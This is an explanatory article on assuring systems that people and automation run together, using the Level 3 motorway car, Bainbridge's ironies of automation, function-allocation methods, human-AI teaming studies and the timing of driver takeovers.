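# Assuring systems that people and machines run together: dividing the work, training both, and monitoring the operator

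## What is a cyber-physical-human system, and what does assuring one mean?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software. Sensors measure the process, the software compares the measurements with a target, and actuators such as motors, valves or brakes correct the difference. Anti-lock brakes, ventilators, autopilots and the emergency shutdown systems of reactors all work this way. In a cyber-physical-human system, people share control with the software, so safety depends on the equipment, the software and the people together. Examples include an airliner and its crew, a reactor and its control-room operators, and a surgical robot and its surgeon.

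The operator of such a system is the person with a duty to control, supervise or rescue it while it runs, and may sit on board or work from a distance. *Adaptive Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Madni, Sievers and Madni, 2018) describes a common split of duties. In normal operation, people plan and make the high-level decisions, and the software carries out the detailed actions. When something goes wrong, people can redirect the system, suspend it or take it over. The software may also take on a person's task when that person asks, or when they have been inactive for too long and do not answer its queries.

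Engineers call this way of working supervisory control. The operator sets goals, monitors the automation and steps in when necessary, while the computer makes the moment-to-moment corrections. For example, a pilot exercises supervisory control when entering an altitude into the autopilot and checking that the aircraft levels off there, but not when holding that altitude by hand.

In safety engineering, harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment, as the US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines it. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car drifting towards the next lane. Risk combines the frequency of harm with its severity, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. Safety in this sense is a matter of degree. Commercial jets had a fatality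 risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

### A car that drives itself on the motorway

A car that drives itself on motorways and asks its driver to take over when it reaches its limits has all of these parts. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, classes it as Level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay engaged throughout. At Level 3, the driver may disengage but must resume control on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human help within set conditions. The difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters legally. According to UN Regulation No. 171, only a system that can manage every situation reasonably expected in the conditions it is designed for may let the driver disengage.

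*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for the motorway car itself. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The rules begin with the operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the machine to work and have shown that it does. The car may drive itself only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing streams of traffic. The upper speed limit is 130 km/h, and a car may exceed 60 km/h in this mode only if it can change lanes by itself while ending the journey safely.

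Manufacturers have chosen narrower domains than the regulation allows. In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements, and it sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022 (Auto.cz, *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*). The German version worked in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later at up to 95 km/h. At the higher speed, the car had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle (T3, *This level 3 autonomous driving system can do 59 mph*). The American version worked at up to 40 mph in clear daylight on certain highway sections in California and Nevada (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*).

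Inside its domain, the car does all of the driving. It stays in its lane, obeys the traffic rules and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, which at 60 km/h is at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. It must avoid a collision when the vehicle ahead brakes fully, and it must continuously check itself for failures. When it approaches a limit, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request that the driver take over. Some limits are known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the planned route, while others arise on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. When the car issues the demand, it also switches off any film or other material on its built-in screens. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can end in a stop.

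The driver has fewer duties, but they are harder to define. The driver switches the system on, may override it at any time, and must resume control when the car asks. Germany's 2017 act on automated driving requires the car to alert the driver with enough time to spare, according to the law firm Ashurst. The driver must then take over "without undue delay". The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the driver must also take over unprompted on realising that the conditions for automated driving no longer hold, or when this is obvious. Courts will have to decide what counts as obvious to a driver who is reading. British law uses a different test, under which a vehicle drives itself if no individual controls it or needs to monitor it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

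Few people have ever owned such a car. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) puts the price of the equipment at €6,000 to €7,000 and reports that BMW and Mercedes-Benz are leaving it out of this year's updated models, partly because of weak demand, narrow operating domains and the manufacturer's liability while the system drives. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* says Mercedes plans to go straight to Level 4, whereas Auto.cz reports that a Level 3 successor for speeds up to 130 km/h is still in development, with no date given. The motorway car is still a useful example because its regulation specifies what the machine must do and where the human's role begins.

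### Why people remain in these systems

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave two largely non-technical reasons why people remain in automated systems: automating some modes of operation costs more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them.

A third reason applies to systems that rely on machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from example data. The National Academies put the best image-recognition algorithm at 97.0 percent correct on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They compare this with the error rate that engineers commonly expect of a safety-critical system, 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper and may not reflect the best current software. A newer figure would hardly change the argument, because even an algorithm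 with 99.9 percent accuracy would have an error rate a million times higher than one in a billion.

The two numbers measure different things, so comparing them takes some care. Accuracy is the share of images the algorithm labels correctly, here 97 out of 100. A system's failure rate counts dangerous failures, usually per hour of operation or per occasion when the system has to act. The National Academies give no unit for their 10⁻⁹, and they apply it to the whole system in their summary but to critical subsystems in their first chapter.

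If a car's camera delivers 30 images a second and the software mislabels 3 percent of them, it makes 3,240 errors in 108,000 images every hour, but not every error would cause a crash. Many would be harmless, such as mistaking a van for a lorry, because the car would brake for either. Others would last only a thirtieth of a second, until the software labelled the next image correctly. If the camera missed an obstacle, radar might still detect it.

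Successive images are nearly the same, so their errors can't be assumed to cancel out. Software that fails to recognise an overturned lorry in one image will probably fail in the next. If each image were an independent trial, the probability of six misses in a row would be 0.03⁶, or about 7 in 10 billion, and a fifth of a second of video would be enough to reach the target. A system can also cause harm when no component is faulty, because it works as intended in a situation that exceeds its abilities. To calculate a system failure rate from component accuracy, an engineer has to know which errors matter, how long they last and what else would catch them.

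The National Academies conclude that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though the learned components cannot. They suggest fault detection, additional sensors, and components that output uncertainty estimates. A driver who takes over on request is a similar safeguard, but an unusual one, because people cause harm as well as prevent it. A human controller may lose track of the situation, miss the signs of a threat or take the wrong action. The gap between the two numbers is a good reason to have safeguards, but it doesn't show that a person is an effective one.

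### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge examined what happens to the person in that position. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. But designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of trouble in operation. They also automate only what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that designers have given little thought to supporting.

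The operator is left mostly with monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill: an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, the process has probably gone wrong and needs unusual actions. Bainbridge inferred that the operator should then be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

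The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time to do this and must decide with minimal information.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory work from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

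Even a fully attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them. The plant's owners installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and that judgement may be of little value if human judgement was inadequate for making them in the first place. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

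Automation thus leaves the operator with work that only someone in continuous control could do well. The better the automation works, the less often the operator has to intervene, and the less practice the job provides. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper in which Bainbridge argues from other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own. One of those studies was preliminary and she knew another from a talk, so the paper cannot establish how large each effect is. But its reasoning has held up. Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, traces it to the premise that removing operators from running a system does not remove the potential for human error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to the point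 about monitoring, that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

Bainbridge thought that only some systems need a human rescuer. She wrote that a system should shut itself down where shutdown is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A human rescuer is useful where failures develop more slowly and the process cannot simply stop, as with an aircraft in the air.

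The motorway car falls somewhere between these cases. It can stop, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. Regulation 157 deals with part of Bainbridge's argument by requiring the car to detect its own limits, so that the driver need not watch the road for an hour waiting for a fault. It does less about the alarm that fails. If the car does not detect that it has left its domain, the remaining protection is a driver who happens to notice, and the German duty to act on obvious reasons relies on that. The regulation's division of work also gives the driver no practice, since someone whose car handles traffic jams will drive through fewer of them by hand.

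Anyone who builds or approves such a system therefore has to settle three questions. The first is whether the tasks left to the operator add up to a job that a person can do. The second is how to train both the machine and the operator, because the machine has to recognise its limits and the operator has to keep up abilities that the daily work no longer exercises. The third is how to monitor the operator. Even a well-trained operator may be asleep, distracted or out of practice on the day, and a person or device has to detect this before the system depends on that operator.

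### What assurance adds to good design

Assurance is the work of showing that a system is safe enough. A design team may answer all three questions well and still not know whether its system meets that standard. Assurance usually produces an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies use the older name, safety case.

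For the motorway car, the main claim might be that on German motorways, in daylight and at up to 95 km/h, the car and its driver together cause serious injuries less often than some stated rate. Several smaller claims would have to support it: the car detects obstacles far enough ahead, it recognises the edge of its domain and prompts the driver to take over in time, drivers who have been watching a film can resume control safely in the time they get, and the car comes to a safe stop when they do not. Track tests can supply evidence about obstacles, but evidence about drivers has to come from trials with the sort of people who will use the car, including people who have grown used to it over months. The assurance case also has to state its assumptions, such as that the driver is awake and in the driver's seat, because the conclusion no longer follows if one is false.

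Separate evidence about the car and the driver would not be enough. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of workshops, that coordination between a system and its operator may itself cause failures. For example, a car and a driver that each perform well can still mishandle the seconds when control passes between them.

Topcu and colleagues add that an assurance argument is useful only in the context its authors made it for, and that they must say what it does and does not guarantee. For example, before Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency confirms that a car approved under Regulation 157 belongs on the national list of self-driving vehicles, it checks that the approval includes the United Kingdom in the operational domain. It also looks for adequate evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated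 the system in Britain.

When a component has learned from data, its operational domain needs separate evidence. Nobody can trust the component on inputs that its training data did not cover, and the National Academies report that existing methods have difficulty deciding whether a new input is covered. A domain that the manufacturer documents as "motorways in daylight" may include inputs that the training data missed, such as low winter sun on a wet road or a trailer of an unfamiliar shape.

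## How should work be divided between the human and the machine?

Function allocation means deciding which tasks the human does, which the machine does and which they share. Designers make this decision even when they give it no thought, and the operator may then be left with what Bainbridge called an "arbitrary collection of tasks". Since 1951, researchers have proposed several ways to make the decision deliberately.

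### Fitts's list

The best-known method began as part of a research plan for American air traffic control. Ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, had to predict what people would do in a future control system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) described four possibilities. These ranged from a fully automatic system with no human operators to one in which people still made most of the decisions, helped by better displays and computers. To choose among them, the group compared what people did well with what the machines of the day did well.

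| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, with great and smooth force |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing their methods | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
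| Judgement | |

Measurements supported some of these entries. In one flight experiment the group cited, pilots wore blindfolds until they were disoriented, then saw either the instrument panel or the ground and had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls when they saw the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground. The group also held that a person can work effectively on only one demanding problem at a time, and that adding more people is the only way around this limit.

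Read literally, the list means that each function should go to whichever is better at it, the human or the machine. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review which found that practitioners still used the list and its variants more than any other allocation technique. But in the 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and they urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. They preferred to have machines monitor people. For example, equipment could make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

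They also wanted the operator's tasks to be active and interesting, because activity keeps people alert, informed and in practice. This advice conflicts with a literal reading of the list. Steering through a traffic jam is repetitive, so a literal reading would assign it to the machine, but then the driver has nothing to do. The list doesn't help decide how much routine work a person needs to remain useful.

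Some entries in Fitts's list are also out of date. The list reserved inductive reasoning for people, but machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts wrote in 1962 that the attempt to make such a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend it as a scientific theory that explains what designers tend to automate, but they don't claim that it works as a design procedure. Their defence of the list's place in history is reasonable, but designers of new systems still need a procedure.

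### Levels and stages of automation

The list assigns each function to either the person or the machine, but people and computers often share a function. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance, with a computer doing part of the work. It proposed a ten-level scale of how much the computer decides and does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a later version of the scale:

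| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Lists a few options |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Acts on it unless the human objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to |
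| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the human |

Neighbouring levels can affect safety very differently. Suppose software recommends a higher dose on a hospital infusion pump while the nurse is out of the room. At level 5, the dose stays the same until the nurse approves the change. At level 6, the pump raises the dose if the nurse doesn't veto the change within a set time.

SAE's levels for cars also rank automation on a single scale, but their numbers do not correspond to these ten. The motorway car does not fit the ten-level scale well. It steers without asking for approval, which suggests level 7 or higher, but the driver can override it at any time, which rules out level 10. None of the ten levels describes a machine that does everything until it asks a person to take over. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reports a related criticism that such scales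 concentrate on dividing authority and neglect collaboration. She adds that nobody meant the scales as rigid design criteria, and that they gave engineers a language for comparing designs.

A single level of automation also does not show which part of a task the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. A reversing camera automates only the first stage. A blind-spot warning automates the first two and leaves the driver to decide whether to change lanes. Automatic emergency braking automates all four.

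The model includes criteria for choosing the level of automation at each stage. A designer proposes a level and asks how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and lowers the level if the answers are unsatisfactory. For air traffic control, the three researchers favoured a high degree of automation in gathering and analysing information, if it was reliable, but less in high-risk decisions. A controller who still makes the decision has a chance to catch a faulty analysis before it affects the aircraft.

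This improves on both the list and the single scale because the effect on the operator becomes a reason for or against automating something. The designer has to predict the size of that effect or measure it in trials, because the model does not provide it.

### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

Cummings wanted a scheme that would make sense to engineers with no training in psychology. She started from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is the practised, nearly automatic correction of small errors, as when a pilot holds an altitude. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, as when a pilot sees an engine warning light, finds the right checklist and works through it. Knowledge-based behaviour is planning from an understanding of how things work, which a person has to do when no procedure fits.

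She added expertise, which people acquire by using their knowledge under very different conditions. In her example, a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, because they consist of measuring an error and correcting it. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well tested. For knowledge-based tasks, the computer can search, filter and organise information, and a person makes the decision. Tasks that require expertise stay with the human, although automation can assist.

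Uncertainty can overturn this order. Holding an aircraft steady and moving a surgical instrument are both skill-based tasks, but in 2014 only the first was automated. An autopilot uses gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite navigation to measure how far the aircraft has strayed. Surgical robots lacked sensors reliable enough for this, so the surgeon guided every movement. Uncertainty also affects rule-based tasks. A computer follows a procedure more consistently than any person, but it may follow the wrong one if a sensor misreads the situation.

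Two accidents in 2009 illustrate the upper end of the scheme. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River instead of trying for an airport, while the flight software calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the aircraft's pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain by hand. On Air France Flight 447, ice in the airspeed sensors produced false readings, and the crew did not cope with the uncertainty, which Cummings attributes to a lack of the appropriate knowledge or expertise. The uncertainty came from the machine itself, so a division of work that suited the aircraft with working sensors became unsuitable within moments.

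Her judgements about what computers could not do are now twelve years old, and they have held up less well than the principle behind them. She thought, for instance, that computer vision was too immature for a driverless car to follow a traffic officer's gestures. Mercedes-Benz began selling its motorway system eight years later. It did this by excluding most of what makes driving uncertain, including pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic. Choosing the operational domain is therefore part of dividing the work, because a narrower domain turns some knowledge-based tasks into rule-based ones, which a machine can do.

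### How dividing the work changes it

All of these methods start from a set of tasks and assign them. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to the comparison between people and machines on which Fitts's list depends. As de Winter and Dodou recount, he accepted the facts in the list but argued that anyone who describes a person in the terms used for machines will eventually be able to build a machine that does better, and so will "design the man out of the system". Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the opposite. He thought a designer should ask how each can make up for what the other lacks.

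In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the assumption, known as the substitution myth, that a machine can take a person's place in a task without changing anything else. Dekker later argued that using a strength of computers creates new strengths and weaknesses in people, often unexpected ones, rather than replacing a human weakness.

When a car takes over steering on a motorway, the driver gains several new tasks. The driver has to know whether the system is on, recognise a transition demand, judge whether conditions still allow automated driving and take back control while the car is moving. A list of what drivers of ordinary cars do would not include these tasks. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) argues more generally that operators cannot simply forget automated tasks. It calls turning controllers into monitors a problematic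 design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result.

Dekker and Woods concluded that developers should stop asking who does what and consider how to make automation a good team player. Gavan Lintern, another human-factors researcher, replied that anyone who wants to work with engineers must keep a concrete interest in function allocation. De Winter and Dodou agree, and note that theories of complementarity do not specify whether to automate a given function. Both sides have a point. Coordination takes real work, which developers won't find by listing abilities. But somebody must still decide whether the car or the driver operates the brakes, and making automation a good team player does not settle that. Developers need a method for assigning functions and then finding the work that each assignment creates.

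### Requirements for an allocation

In *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014), Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett proposed five requirements for dividing work between people and machines. Each party must be able to perform every function it is given, and must also be able to perform all of its functions together. The division must require only reasonable teamwork and must suit the way the work unfolds over time. It should also result from deliberate design, not be a by-product of what was easy to automate.

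Many allocations fail the requirement that a person be able to perform all their assigned functions together. A nurse may be able to answer any one of six alarms but not all six at once. A designer who checks functions one at a time, as Fitts's list encourages, will miss this problem.

*Coactive Design*, published the same year by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, gives a method for finding the coordination work. Its main tool is an interdependence table, in which each row lists a small part of the task and the abilities it requires. For each possible arrangement, the designer marks whether the performer can do that part reliably, can do it but not reliably, needs help, or cannot do it. The designer also marks whether the other party could make the work faster or more reliable, must assist, or cannot help.

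One row for the motorway car might be recognising that the lane markings have ended. The car can do this imperfectly, and a driver who is watching the road could make it more reliable. To help, the driver would need a display of the car's estimate of where the lane is, a way to predict what the car will do next, and a way to correct it. Johnson and colleagues call these three needs observability, predictability and directability. If the driver is allowed to watch a film, this help is unavailable, and the designer has to make the car reliable enough without it.

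Johnson's team used the approach when it won the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams controlled simulated disaster-response robots. The result is encouraging, but a single win cannot show how much was due to the method and how much to the team's ability.

Some coordination work appears only when people start using the system. *The machine as a partner* distinguishes the task that designers prescribe from the activity that people actually perform. It describes PRODEC, a method that puts expert operators into simulated scenarios while the design can still change. In a project on fighter aircraft, pilots worked with a virtual assistant while researchers looked for functions that emerged from the collaboration, then used what they found to redesign the assistant and the pilots' training. The paper presents PRODEC as work in progress, but the underlying idea is sound because a table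 can contain only the interactions its makers thought of.

### Allocating the work of the motorway car

The motorway car drives itself at up to 95 km/h and lets the driver watch a film. A designer can use Cummings's scheme to make a first allocation of work between driver and car, then test that allocation against Feigh and Pritchett's requirements.

| Function | Kind of task | First allocation |
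|---|---|---|
| Sensing the road and traffic | Skill-based, with more uncertainty in spray or low sun | Car |
| Predicting what other vehicles will do | Rule-based in steady traffic, knowledge-based near an accident | Car |
| Deciding whether to follow, slow down, stop or request a takeover | Rule-based within the domain | Car |
| Steering and braking | Skill-based | Car |
| Fallback when the car reaches a limit | Often knowledge-based, because the cause may be unfamiliar | Driver |

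In steady traffic, the car and the driver can each manage their share of the work. The car handles all the driving tasks at once, as computers can, and the driver only has to stay awake, in the seat and ready to respond. A planned exit also causes little difficulty, because the car can prompt the driver early to take over.

The worst moment is different, for example when a load falls from the lorry ahead in heavy spray. The car has to detect the object, brake or steer, stay in its lane, issue a transition demand, switch off the film, check whether the driver is responding and prepare to stop. It can do all of this in parallel, unless the spray has impaired the camera that several of these functions depend on. If so, those functions all get worse together, including the stop that should protect the occupants.

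The driver has to notice the demand, look up, find the other vehicles, work out what is wrong, choose between braking and steering, and take the wheel. An ordinary driver can do each of these things, but not all at the same time. The pilots in the experiment that Fitts and colleagues cited needed 1.35 seconds to begin a correction after they saw the ground. At 95 km/h, the car would travel about 36 metres in that time. The pilots knew what they were about to be asked to do, so a driver who is watching a film and doesn't expect the demand will probably take longer.

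The first allocation therefore fails, although every row of the table looked sensible. The fallback should be divided between the car and the driver. The car should handle anything that cannot wait, using sensors unaffected by the original fault, and the driver should take over only when there is time. Regulation 157 largely divides the fallback this way, because it leaves both emergency braking and the minimum risk manoeuvre to the car.

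German law requires the driver to take over unprompted when there are obvious grounds to do so, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of the allocation. The driver has to monitor for those grounds while being allowed to look away from the road. A person can do both only if the signs are noticeable without looking, such as a siren or a violent jolt. An assurance case that relied on the driver to notice missing lane markings would depend on something the driver can't do while looking away.

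### Do people and machines do better together?

Most of these methods rest on the hope that a person and a machine together will outperform either alone. Cummings wrote in 2014 that people and computers are far more powerful as a team, especially under uncertainty. One of her examples was a search task in which a single operator controlled several robots. Results were up to 50 percent better when the operator could coach the automation than when the automation worked by itself. This shows that the person added something, but the comparison doesn't include the operator working without the automation.

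In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

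Adding an AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to worsen the results. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent.

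Some arithmetic shows why a weaker partner can do harm. Suppose that a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person reviews every answer. If the person corrects four of the ten errors but also overrules five of the 90 right answers, the combination gets 89 right and would have done better without the review. In general, if the machine's error rate is *e*, the person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *h* of its right answers, then the review helps only when

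*c* × *e* > *h* × (1 − *e*).

If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to prevent more errors than they introduce. At an error rate of 1 percent, the ratio must exceed 99, so a more accurate machine needs a more discerning reviewer. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, however. A reviewer who causes many harmless delays but prevents one explosion may be well worth having.

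The experiments date from between January 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are old and their scores are out of date. The pattern may still hold, since it depends on the relative strength of the person and the machine, but only newer experiments can confirm that. Julian Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same research in 2025, in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. Combinations did relatively better in the experiments that gave this feedback, which suggests that some of the shortfall arose because people had no chance to learn when to trust the machine. However, this comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

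Most of the tasks in this research only partly resemble the control of physical systems. Typically, a participant looked at a case, such as an image or a review, saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The case did not change in the meantime, and a mistake hurt nobody. An operator of a car or a reactor has to act as well as judge while the process keeps changing, and may have been idle for an hour beforehand. The experiments most closely resemble the decision stage of Parasuraman and colleagues' model, for example when a doctor reviews an automated diagnosis or a control-room operator considers a recommended action.

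The experiments also provide little evidence about function allocation in the strict sense, because the person and the AI usually worked on the same question. Only three assigned separate parts of a task to each party in advance, which is too few to show whether this works better. Emergency braking suggests that it can, since the driver and the braking system each act where the other is weak, and the driver does not have to approve each stop.

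Before the meta-analysis appeared, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a study for the US Air Force, judged that a combination will not outperform both the people and the AI working alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. A driver who is watching a film meets few of these conditions when the car issues a transition demand. Trials with real drivers are needed to find out whether that driver makes the car safer, because the way the work is divided cannot settle this in advance.

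## How should control pass between them during operation?

A division of work that suits a clear motorway may not suit roadworks a few kilometres later, so most systems let control pass between the operator and the machine during operation. In adaptable automation, the operator chooses when to transfer control, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot to land by hand. In adaptive automation, the machine transfers control based on its measurements of the process or the operator. For example, software may take over a task when the operator stops responding to its queries.

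The motorway car combines the two. The driver decides when to switch the system on or override it, and the car decides when to issue a transition demand or stop by itself.

### Who has final authority

In adaptable automation, the operator has final authority because control moves only when the operator decides it should. Adaptive automation needs an explicit rule about who has that authority. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) proposes that one human, the team leader, should be responsible for everything the people and machines do together, even when the machine reassigns tasks. Each part of the system has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without asking the level above, and refers every other decision upwards. If a part can't find a safe action, it enters a fail-safe mode and informs the rest of the system.

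This arrangement lets a machine reassign work quickly without gaining authority that nobody gave it, but asking a person for permission takes time. A car that detects a child in the road cannot wait for permission, so its designers have to authorise emergency braking in advance. For that second or two, the car has final authority, within limits that people have set.

An operator may also have legal authority but be unable to use it. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) cites the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Flight-control software called MCAS wrongly calculated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle and pushed the nose down, while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. The software could not detect that the pilots were working against it, and its commands prevailed. An operator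 therefore has final authority in practice only if they can see what the machine is doing, stop it with a simple action, and rely on it not to start again.

### A takeover, step by step

Suppose that the motorway car approaches roadworks that are missing from its map. Six things have to happen, although some of them may overlap.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The car recognises that it is approaching a limit | It recognises the limit late or not at all |
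| Warning | The car alerts the driver with sound, light or vibration | The driver misses a light on the dashboard |
| Looking up | The driver turns from the film to the road | The driver is asleep |
| Understanding | The driver finds the other vehicles and works out what is wrong | The driver sees the cones but not the car alongside |
| Acting | The driver takes the wheel and pedals, then steers or brakes | The driver is still holding a phone |
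| Stabilising | The driver brings the car back to steady driving | The driver swerves, or brakes and does nothing more |

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), gives the usual thresholds as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. The measurement therefore stops before the driver has stabilised the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision, so such drivers can have short takeover times and still crash.

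A person can also take over without a request from the automation. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (De Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) cites an analysis of 159,840 occasions when self-driving test vehicles in the United States stopped driving themselves. In three-quarters of them, a person took over before the automation had recognised a problem. These people were trained safety drivers whose job was to watch the road, and a driver watching a film would have caught few of the same problems.

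### How much warning the driver needs

A requested takeover can succeed only if

warning time > takeover time.

The warning time runs from the request until the car reaches its limit. The car has to recognise that limit from a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the warning time. At 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h, it has to recognise the limit 300 metres ahead to give 10 seconds of warning.

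The car can easily give early warning when the limit is on a map. For a motorway exit or known roadworks, de Winter and colleagues suggest that it could give 20 seconds or more. An unexpected obstacle is harder because the sensors have to find it. Researchers have most often studied a warning time of 7 seconds, which at 120 km/h requires the car to detect the obstacle from 233 metres away. De Winter and colleagues doubt that sensors can do this reliably. They add that a car that can detect an obstacle at that distance should also be able to brake for it, so it has little reason to hand a potentially lethal situation to a person. This is a further reason to leave emergencies to the car, as Regulation 157 largely does.

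Some cars give the driver almost no warning to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. At 30 metres a second, a car covers about 15 metres in half a second. The drivers of these cars would have had to notice the drift themselves.

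A driver who touches the wheel just before the limit still has to avoid whatever lies there, so Liang and colleagues add a buffer to the takeover time. They calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from studies that recommended a particular warning time. The total of 8.65 seconds requires about 260 metres of foresight at 30 metres a second. Recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies tested different situations and judged success differently.

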